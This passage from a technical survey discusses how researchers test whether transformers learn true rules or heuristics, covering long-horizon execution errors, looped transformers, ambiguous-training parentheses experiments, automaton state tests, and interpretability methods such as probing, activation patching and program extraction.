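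All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the best model, Qwen3-32B, had to answer directly, without written reasoning, it completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A constant error rate would have had to be nearly 5% from the first turn to produce that many failures.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long input alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Models that wrote out their reasoning were not affected by it. One of these, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn,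 the most of any model in the 2025 tests.

The researchers conclude that failures on long, simple tasks come from errors in execution, not reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) reports that other recent work often concludes the same. The experiment supports this as far as planning is concerned, since the models had nothing to plan, but it does not show that they had a general procedure for addition. The first turn adds a number to zero, which only requires a lookup, and later totals tend to be larger. Part of the decline could therefore come from a heuristic for addition that works less well on larger numbers. Such a heuristic cannot explain self-conditioning, because the comparisons that showed it held the turn fixed and changed only the history.

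"Execution" also covers more than one ability. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models wrote down a counter and read it back at every step, with blocks of other text inserted between steps. The insertions disrupted the counter far more than they disrupted the processing within each step. So a model can lose track of which step it is on and still be able to perform each operation.

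### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it has no fixed limit on the number of steps and can take more of them on a longer input. Errors can still build up from one loop to the next.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two such designs on inputs of up to 12 tokens. The task was to follow chains of relations, as in going from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city. In the first design, the model kept the current entity in one place and moved its attention to the next relation with each loop. In the second, each relation's position received an entity from the previous position and passed on a new one. Both procedures kept working somewhat beyond the training length and then broke down.

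In the first design, the stored state became less usable on longer inputs. On inputs of length 30, the model took the correct next step 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. When the researchers replaced its current state with the one from the same chain cut off at length 20, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The new state included the right current entity but not the answer to the next step, so the model could still apply a relation once it had a usable state.

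In the second design, a state could contain the right entity and still fail to produce the next step. After extra loops, the researchers could read the correct entity from the state 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the state raised the score to 0.698. The same vector worked at later positions, including steps beyond the training range, so it was not supplying the answer to a particular chain. It restored individual steps, which is a weaker result than repairing a whole long run.

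Liang and colleagues describe the result with a more general version of pᵗ. Let h_k be the chance of a first error at step k, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of completing K steps is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_K)

This holds even if the steps are not independent. When states deteriorate, h_k rises with k and success falls faster than with a constant error rate. The models rarely recovered from an error, because the first design overwrites earlier states and the second keeps them in a form it can no longer use.

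Mohsenvand found a similar problem in a looped network that carried continuous numbers from one loop to the next. On a graph-search task, the right answer's lead over the alternatives was about 15 at depths seen in training, but at greater depths it fell to between −0.6 and 4.4. A design that instead rebuilt its state at every loop from the input and a set of yes-or-no comparisons made no errors on the same test graphs.

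Looped models can also succeed on longer inputs without following the intended steps. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model starts with a number, repeatedly multiplies it by a given number and adds 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 50. If two successive multipliers are 10 and 5, a number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves the remainder 6 whatever s is. The steps that produced s therefore don't affect the answer, and a model can answer many long chains from their last few steps. The researchers found models that generalised to longer chains although the earlier intermediate results were barely detectable inside them.

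### Repairs without retraining

These cases suggest a way to diagnose a failure on longer inputs. The tester keeps the trained weights, changes one condition that could be causing execution errors, and sees whether accuracy returns.

| Suspected cause | Change at test time | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Lower the temperature in steps | Accuracy on long inputs rises as attention sharpens |
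| Unfamiliar positions | Give a short input the position numbers of a long one, or squeeze a long input into the familiar range | The short input fails, or the long one succeeds |
| Rounding | Run the model with more digits of precision | Accuracy returns on long inputs |

How to change the positions depends on the encoding. Moving a short string from positions 1–20 to 1,001–1,020 tests learned position vectors but not a relative encoding, because the distances between tokens stay the same. For a relative encoding, the tester has to leave gaps between the position numbers. A failure after squeezing positions together is hard to interpret, because this also creates spacings the model has not seen.

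Numerical precision matters most when a model counts or averages. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds 257 to 256. A model that has to compare two such counts may fail only because of this rounding, and running the same weights with 32-bit numbers would restore the difference.

A successful repair is evidence that the model has the rule only if the repair supplies no part of the answer. Using one temperature for all inputs is therefore acceptable, but adding attention to the correct tokens is not. The tester should also choose the setting on separate examples and keep it fixed, since a setting tuned to each test could compensate for a wrong procedure.

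A failed repair is much weaker evidence about whether the model has the right rule, because lowering the temperature can help some heads while damaging others that need to spread their attention, for instance to count. Veličković and colleagues found that their temperature adjustment did not work well on Gemma 2B when applied only at test time. The numbers in their tasks often spanned several tokens, so a head sometimes had to attend to more than one. When they also used the adjustment during fine-tuning, accuracy improved on nearly all of the 30 tasks.

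### Was it ever the rule?

One could object that a procedure which breaks at greater length was never the rule. Mohsenvand himself assumes that an algorithm is correct on inputs of every size, and a learned structure, as defined for the toy task, has to be right on every valid input. On this view, the network that scored 42% had learned a heuristic for small sets. If its mistakes could be excused as execution errors, so could those of any heuristic, since every heuristic is the rule plus some errors.

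A model that applies the right rule imprecisely responds differently to repair than one that has learned the wrong rule. Lowering the temperature corrected the network's answers on sets of all sizes, although it added no information about which item was largest. No such setting would fix an adder that works out carries from five columns. More precise arithmetic would make it follow the five-column procedure more exactly, and it would still get 999…9 + 1 wrong. Dilution also doesn't explain every failure on large sets, since Mohsenvand's softmax network remained wrong on most of them after the dilution was gone.

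The objection still holds for the model as people use it. At its original temperature, the network gives wrong answers on most large sets, and the better procedure in its weights doesn't help anyone who relies on those answers. The repair is evidence of what the model learned in training, and a developer can use it to decide whether to change the attention mechanism or the training data.

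## How can training data be designed so that two rules come apart?

The tests described so far involve finding inputs or repairs that reveal a trained model's procedure. They don't change the training data, which often contain a few inputs on which the rule and the heuristic differ. A researcher who builds the training data can leave those inputs out.

In an ambiguous-training test, every training example fits two named rules, and the test set contains only examples on which the rules disagree. Each test answer is evidence for one rule over the other, and neither answer contradicts the training data. The test shows which rule a model tends to learn, and the researcher decides which one was intended.

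HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, made the testing half of this design well known. It contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on a heuristic, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another that contains all its words. In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen also controlled the training data in a study of how networks turn English statements into questions.

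### Counting parentheses or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied the design to strings of parentheses, which a model must accept or reject. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

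| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `))((` | Accept | Reject | Test only |

All strings in the study have an even length, so `(()` only illustrates the rules, while `((()` could occur. Each model was trained for five passes over 200,000 different strings of up to 40 tokens. Half of these strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The 1,000 test strings also had at most 40 tokens, but all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and incorrect nesting.

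The researchers trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. For each combination of settings they trained 15 models, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution.

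A model's nesting score is the share of test strings it rejects, so a model that nests scores 100% and one that counts scores 0%. When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers, one cluster scored near zero and another scored high, as expected. But 18 models formed a third cluster that accepted every string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so these models scored about 55%, which could look like guessing, but they gave nearly identical answers to individual strings.

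This heuristic doesn't fit the training data. It accepts every nested string, but also about half of the strings that break both rules, so it would classify only about 75% of the training strings correctly. The 18 models must therefore have used some other procedure on familiar strings and relied on the first symbol only on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. In support of this, many models that ended up counting had passed through a stage with a score of about 55%, and weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network, eliminated the third cluster.

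### Depth, weight decay and seeds

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 models use the first symbol, and the rest count | All models count |
| 2 | Most models lean towards nesting | Models lean towards nesting more consistently |
| 3 | Scores vary widely | More models count |

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. A plausible reason is that the rule takes two steps, comparing the counts at every position and then checking whether any comparison failed. But two-layer models followed it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made models with the same settings behave more alike, favouring nesting at two layers and counting at one and three. The number of heads made no significant difference. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order could move a model's score by more than 90 points.

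The scores are less clearly divided than Li and colleagues suggest when they take the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or does not. By the researchers' own criterion, only 53% of the models settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80%. Just 28 scored 90% or more, and only three rejected every test string. Many models that the study describes as nesting therefore follow the nesting rule approximately.

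### Attention that predicts the rule without carrying it out

The researchers also asked whether they could predict a model's choice without using any test strings. The string `())(((` satisfies neither rule, and it violates the nesting rule only at the third token, where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. On strings like this, some attention heads separated violations from all other positions by giving them either more attention or less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both types of position.

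Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on training-like strings rejected most test strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most test strings had such a head.

Much of this could reflect the training settings, which also influence the heads. To check, the researchers predicted the choices of held-back models and scored each predictor by how often it ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one, where 0.5 is chance. When the held-back models shared their settings with other models, depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted the choice better (0.95) than hierarchical heads did (0.85). When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, the settings did little better than chance (0.54), but the heads were still predictive (0.73).

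An attention head can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule without helping to implement it. To test this, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attended more to violations then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads helped implement it. Other heads attended more to violations only if the string's last position was itself a violation. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the heads' original attention patterns had been reducing nesting even though the heads predicted it.

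For this last result, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on test strings. When they instead used behaviour on training-like strings, as a prediction requires, the ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that adjusted to the last position switched to consistently favouring violations on test strings. The ablation lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6 points on average, so an experiment on familiar data would have missed most of its effect.

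### The same design with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. A model can form a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does". Moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

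All the training sentences were of the ambiguous type. The models differed essentially only in their seeds, and all were perfect on held-out sentences, but on the test sentences they split into two clusters, one for each rule. In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on most training-like sentences. Of these 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too, so the presence of such a head helps predict the rule, but much less well than in the parentheses task. Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, so here too the attention pattern predicted the rule without being necessary for it.

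### Steering a model towards one rule

If two rules agree on every training string, the designer can still choose how often each type of string appears. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, adjusted these frequencies to influence which parentheses rule a model learns, without adding any string on which the two rules disagree.

Wang and Murfet's method relies on a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how fast the volume of weight settings around a trained solution shrinks as the allowed increase in error, ε, gets smaller. When a small ε is halved, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ, so if it falls to one eighth, λ is about 3. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights barely raise the error. In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions have the same error on n examples, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ grow roughly as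 n raised to the difference between the two λ values. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet treat the link between them as a hypothesis.

For 30 of the models from the parentheses study, the researchers estimated how much each of 1,024 training strings would raise or lower λ if it were more common. Two types of string affected nesting and counting models differently. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one type, and the running count of closing parentheses exceeds that of opening ones for much of the string. The researchers made more strings of each type, added them to the data in place of other rejected strings, and trained 100 models on each version.

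| Training data | Example of an added string | Average nesting score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| More almost nested strings | `(())))` | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | `))(())` | 50% |

Both rules reject both examples, yet replacing less than a fifth of the data with almost nested strings made all 100 models learn the counting rule. As predicted, these strings raised λ for models that use the nesting rule and left it nearly unchanged for models that use the counting rule.

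The almost equal strings also moved the models in the intended direction, but not for the expected reason. The theory predicted that they would raise λ for counting models, but λ fell for all models, and most for those that nest. The experiment confirms that training data can influence which rule a model learns, although the theory passed only one of its two tests. A control that replaced the same number of strings without using the estimates of λ would show how much the theory adds.

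These results also limit what an ambiguous-training test can show about an architecture. For example, a finding that three-layer transformers often count applies to the particular mix of strings used in training. A different mix can change the result, even if every string still fits both rules.

### Rules that nobody named

Li and colleagues noticed the first-symbol heuristic because it produced a distinctive pattern of answers, but other rules could go unnoticed. Suppose a model accepts a string if the counts are equal, the first parenthesis opens and the last one closes. This rule fits every training string. It would reject `))((` but accept `())(()`. Among test strings of 20 tokens, it would reject about 81%, so a tester who treats any score above 80% as evidence of nesting would misclassify it. There is no evidence that any of the 270 models used this rule, but a high score alone does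 not rule it out.

The test also contains only one type of disagreement, because no string satisfies the nesting rule and breaks the counting rule. The correct answer under the nesting rule is always "reject", so a model that tends to reject unfamiliar strings appears to have learned that rule. Early in training, most models did reject the test strings, probably because the rejected strings in their training data were more varied than the accepted ones. A tester can reduce the risk of misreading the results by comparing answers string by string and sorting the errors by features such as the first and last symbols.

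### Comparing states instead of rules

Another test, which needs no rival rule, treats the task as a finite automaton and checks whether the model tracks the automaton's states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two beginnings of a sequence lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation has the same outcome after both. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of parity, where reading a 0 doesn't change the state. The strings 1 and 10 are therefore equivalent, and adding another 1 to either makes the number of ones even.

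Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into two measurements in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Both use the set of continuations a model accepts, meaning those in which it gives every token a probability above a cutoff such as 1%.

- **Compression.** Two sequences that lead to the same state should have the same accepted continuations.
- **Distinction.** For two sequences that lead to different states, the model should accept the right continuations after one and reject them after the other. The test uses the shortest continuations that separate the two states.

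Suppose a model writes nested parentheses, with some limit on depth. The prefixes `(` and `(()` each leave one parenthesis open, so they have the same state, while `((` leaves two open. Either parenthesis can come next after all three prefixes, so testing only the next token doesn't distinguish the two states. Two closing parentheses in a row, however, are valid only after `((`.

Vafa and colleagues show that single-token tests can be very misleading. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, a player may use any column that is not full, so a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. This model fails the distinction test because it accepts the same continuations from every board position.

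The main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. Transformers read an origin, a destination and a series of turns, and predicted the next turn. The state is the current intersection and the destination. All three models in the table predicted legal turns nearly every time. Precision is the share of a model's separating continuations that really separate the states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model finds.

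| Routes in the training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random routes could tell different states apart but often failed to recognise that two routes had reached the same state. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed 8% of its trips legally, down from 99%. When they replaced 75% of the turns, the model trained on random routes still completed 74% of its trips legally.

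To test whether these models had the right map but made occasional errors when following it, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the random-route model made them. They then reconstructed a street map from each set of routes. The map from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes, so random errors don't explain the result.

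The 2024 study also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged further clues differently depending on which set it had seen.

### What later versions found

Some of the original failure on taxi routes may have come from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used six passes through the random routes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer then completed 85% of trips when three quarters of the turns were replaced, and gave identical continuations for 65% of pairs of routes that led to the same state. This second score, which measures compression, is defined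 slightly differently from the 2024 one, so the increase from 50% to 65% is only suggestive. The paper also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, which encourages it to summarise the past compactly. This raised the two results to 95% and 71%, but the model still treated many equivalent routes differently.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the states when they learn something new. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled sequences, and examined its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with many random labellings. If a model uses the states, sequences with the same state should get the same prediction under each labelling, and sequences with different states should often get different ones.

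One task followed a walker on a line of five positions. The pretrained transformer always predicted legal moves. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. On the board game Othello, pretraining left the transformer's score for equal states unchanged at about 0.70 and reduced its score for different states from 0.84 to 0.62.

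In these errors, the models tended to merge states that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle positions on the line, from which the walker can go either way. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct Othello boards, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the right set of legal moves. The test thus uncovered a plausible heuristic, tracking just enough to choose the next move, without anyone having to specify it in advance. The test does not prove that a model lacks the full state, because a model may track the position for its original task but fail to use that information during fine-tuning.

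*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) makes the same comparison inside the model. It measures how much the sets of active neurons for two sequences overlap. The overlap should be large if the sequences have the same state and small if their states differ.

### Longer and sparser versions

The test strings in the parentheses study are no longer than the training strings, so greater length cannot explain which rule a model follows. Both rules only compare counts, so the C-RASP theory predicts that transformers can extend either one to longer strings. Testing longer random strings would be a poor way to distinguish the rules, because they disagree less often as strings get longer.

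| Length of a random string | Share on which counting and nesting disagree |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 40 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

A model that counts would appear to get better at nesting, as its accuracy would rise from 84% to 97.5%. A tester should therefore use only strings on which the two rules disagree, at every length. If a model follows the nesting rule at 40 tokens and the counting rule at 400, its procedure has changed with length, and averaging over random strings would hide that change.

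For sparsity, the two rules could be the flip-flop rule and a heuristic that uses only the last 50 instructions. Training strings would never go more than 50 instructions without a write or read, and test strings of the same length would always have a longer gap before the final read. Liu and colleagues' sparse test is similar, but their training data contained a few long gaps. Removing them makes both rules fit the training data equally well, but it also makes long gaps entirely new to the model, so a failure could then come from the unfamiliar distance instead of a window. If accuracy dropped abruptly to chance just beyond 50 instructions, that would favour the window, though a positional encoding that fails at that distance could look the same.

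State tests adapt more directly. In the flip-flop language, `w 0` leads to the same state as `w 0` followed by 200 ignores, so a model should treat the two alike. It should also distinguish `w 0` from `w 1` when 200 ignores follow each. A model with a short window fails to distinguish them, which is a distinction error. The toggle heuristic that Zhou suspected in the undo task produces a compression error instead. Writing 1 twice and undoing once leaves the same stored bits as writing 1 once, but a model that toggles would return 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

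Dilution can also make a model treat a short and a long sequence that lead to the same state differently, so a compression error does not by itself indicate a heuristic. To tell dilution from a heuristic, the tester would have to combine the comparison with a repair such as a lower temperature. The results of state tests also depend on which pairs the tester samples. For example, a model with a window of 300 instructions passes every comparison with 200 ignore instructions. The tester must also know the true states, which is possible for flip-flops, street maps and board games but not for most ordinary text.

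## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

State tests mostly evaluate a model by its outputs. A researcher with access to the model itself can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. After every layer, each token has a vector of activations. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these vectors and the model's weights to work out what procedure the model follows.

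### Three ways to look inside

In probing, a researcher tries to read a quantity off a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, wanted to know where Llama3-8B works out the answer to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran the model on prompts that it answers correctly and saved the vector at each token after each layer. For each token and layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the answer from the vector, and scored it on new prompts. The probes were accurate only at the last token, the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

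A probe can detect information that the model does not use, and a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

Activation patching tests what the model uses by copying activations from one run into another. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to associative recall. In this task, a model reads key-value pairs, such as `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1`, and then a query that repeats one of the keys, such as `C`. It must return the value that followed that key, here `3`. Patching takes three runs.

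1. Run the model on the original sequence and save its activations.
2. Replace the first `C` with another letter and run the model again. Nothing now links `C` to 3, so the model loses the answer.
3. Run the altered sequence once more, but overwrite the activations of one token after the first layer with the saved ones.

If restoring the `3` brings the answer back, the first layer must have recorded at that token that a `C` came just before it, and a later layer must have found that record. This two-step method is called induction. If restoring the final `C` brings the answer back, the first layer has retrieved it by itself.

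Ablation removes parts of a model to see what depends on them. Nikankin and colleagues used it to test whether a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, were enough for arithmetic. They replaced the activations of everything else with their averages over all arithmetic prompts, which removed any information about the particular prompt. The remaining parts kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. The removed parts may still matter on prompts unlike those tested.

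### Similar scores, different mechanisms

Arora and colleagues used patching to compare transformers with state-space models on sequences of 32 pairs. The table gives the probability that each of four of their models assigned to the right answer. Based combines a low-compute form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few tokens immediately before it. DeltaNet and Mamba are recurrent designs.

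| Model | Original sequence | Key altered | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7% | 8% | 98.5% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 85% |

The transformer and Based perform induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet seem to retrieve the answer directly in one layer. Accuracy alone would have shown only that some models do slightly better than others.

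But the researchers then looked inside Mamba's layers and revised their conclusion. Each layer begins with a short convolution, and Mamba failed at the task when they removed it. By patching the convolution's output, they found that it moved information about a key to the next key in the sequence in nine of the ten Mamba models that had made progress on the task. In `C 3 F`, for example, information about `C` moves to `F`. Mamba therefore also links the key to its value first and retrieves it afterwards, but does both within one layer. The first experiment couldn't detect this because it only patched activations between layers.

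The mechanism also depends on the task. In a harder version, where a key and its value can be several tokens apart, Mamba could learn the task without convolutions, and when it did, it used two-layer induction like a transformer. These comparisons used the same kind of sequences as training, so they do not show which mechanism would work better on longer sequences.

### Two procedures for tracking state

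Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did connect mechanism to length. Their models read a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and predicted the order after each one. With the objects A, B and C, for example:

| Rearrangement | Order afterwards | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | A C B | 1 |
| Move the last object to the front | B A C | 3 |
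| Swap positions 1 and 2 | A B C | 4 |

Moving the last of three objects to the front counts as two swaps, because two swaps produce the same result. The parity of the order is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. Parity is also simple to define, since a model only has to track whether there have been an odd or even number of odd rearrangements (those that take an odd number of swaps).

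The researchers trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, mostly one with 160 million weights, on sequences of 100 rearrangements. They considered four procedures that a transformer might use.

| Procedure | Layers needed for T rearrangements |
|---|---|
| Apply one rearrangement after another | Proportional to T |
| Compute everything at once (three objects only) | A fixed number |
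| Combine neighbouring rearrangements, then combine the results, and so on | Proportional to log T |
| Compute the parity first, then find the rest by combining neighbours | A fixed number for the parity, proportional to log T for the rest |

They found evidence only for the last two, which they call the associative and the parity-associative algorithm. The associative algorithm is the pairing method from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Even two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce models that used different algorithms.

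To tell the procedures apart, Li and colleagues made pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, replaced the activations of the first few tokens with those from the original sequence. If a model combines neighbours, information about the first rearrangement spreads to about twice as many tokens with each layer, so recovering the original answer should require replacing about twice as many tokens at each deeper layer.

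All models showed this pattern when the two final orders had the same parity. When the parities differed, associative models still showed it, but parity-associative models did not. In those models, the parity was settled across the whole sequence at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring the beginning of the sequence after those layers recovered some information about the original order but left the parity wrong.

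Other evidence agreed with this division:

- **Probes.** In parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. A probe for the order of three objects then gave the right order a probability of about one third, as one would expect if only the parity was available. In associative models, a probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all, although the order itself, which determines the parity, was readable there.
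- **Attention.** Parity-associative models had heads that attended mainly to odd rearrangements. With three objects, one head gave them significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in the associative model was 3%.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then became much less accurate. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and their accuracy on order and parity fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models began to get the order wrong at lengths where they still got the parity right. At those lengths, a model might answer B C A instead of A B C, which has the same parity, but not A C B.

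Parity isn't a heuristic in the sense used here, though Li and colleagues call it one, because computing it correctly never rules out the right order. The weak part of this procedure is the remaining step, which they describe as brittle and possibly based on memorisation. The associative models follow a correct method over a limited range. Seven rounds of pairing cover 128 rearrangements, so a model that learned only as many rounds as it needed would fail soon after 100. Unfamiliar positions could cause the same drop.

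The researchers also warn that a model using one of the procedures must show these patterns, but that another procedure could produce them too. The evidence that the models don't apply the rearrangements one by one is stronger, because they don't show the pattern this would require. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise found that language models working with ordinary sentences collect the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a state step by step.

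### Extracting a whole program

The C-RASP theory predicts the tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs, but it does not show that trained models carry out C-RASP programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to extract such programs. Their method first rewrites a small transformer as a program with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. This translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by an amount that depends on its contents.

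The exact program is usually far too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers therefore remove every part that hardly affects the output, and replace learned numbers with simple operations where possible. This left three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. The program for a one-layer model that does the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

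One extracted program handles nested parentheses with a maximum depth of four. At each position, it lists which tokens may come next.

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line gives all tokens so far equal attention, which yields the share of each type. After a start marker and `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening parentheses and 1/4 for closing ones. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the share of one token. The share of opening parentheses exceeds that of closing ones by this amount, so one parenthesis is still open. The second line allows another opening parenthesis if fewer than four are open, a closing one if any are open, and the end of the string if none are. The last two lines turn these rules into predictions.

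Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the model's output on at least 90% of random inputs. They trained the models on lengths up to 50 and compared them with the programs on lengths up to 150.

| Tasks | Success where models generalised in length | Success where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
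| Formal languages, such as nested parentheses | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Extraction worked much better for models that generalised. The researchers call this the most direct evidence so far that such transformers carry out short RASP programs.

Part of the difference may come from how Huang and colleagues measured success. A model that breaks down beyond 50 tokens can make irregular errors there, and a program has to reproduce those errors to match it. When they compared models and programs only on training lengths, they could extract programs from some of the models that had failed to generalise, but not from others, so the measure does not explain the whole difference.

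A failed extraction does not prove that a model lacks a short program. Extraction failed on the model for parentheses of depth three because its layer normalisation could not be replaced with a linear step, but the models for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs.

Earlier attempts at extraction had easier targets. Several projects tried to recover programs from transformers that a compiler, Tracr, had built from RASP code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) changed the architecture before training so that researchers could convert the trained model into code. Huang and colleagues worked with ordinary trained transformers, but only small ones that each performed one task. Nobody has yet shown that their method works on large language models.

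### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic in large language models looks less like a short program. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics" in which about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Some neurons directly raise the scores of plausible answers, while others respond to a property of one number and pass that information to later layers. These neurons appeared gradually during training and already explained most of the model's correct answers early on, so there was no sign that they had replaced a different method.

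These results cover only prompts the model answered correctly, with numbers small enough to be single tokens (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B). Longer numbers consist of several tokens, which the model must combine, so a mechanism found for numbers up to 1,000 does not show how the model handles 20-digit numbers.

Later work partly supports and partly challenges this account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and finds one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. This resembles a combination of partial methods, although two cooperating pathways are more organised than an unordered bag of heuristics.

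Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a more unified method. They studied three language models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. The models add two numbers much as one adds angles on a clock face. The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to odd numbers is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it could help represent a circle with a period of two. If so, the label "heuristic" depends partly on the level of description, and it is more useful to ask which numbers the combined mechanism fails on.

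### Many attention patterns for one task

The strongest objections to inferring a model's procedure from its internals also come from studies of parentheses. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for brackets nested to a limited depth, the attention pattern of one layer can be nearly random while the whole model still solves the task, because other parts can compensate. Models that learned the task through ordinary training also had very different attention patterns. A researcher who looks for one expected pattern could wrongly conclude that a model lacks the rule. The opposite mistake is also possible, as with the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule but were not needed to carry it out.

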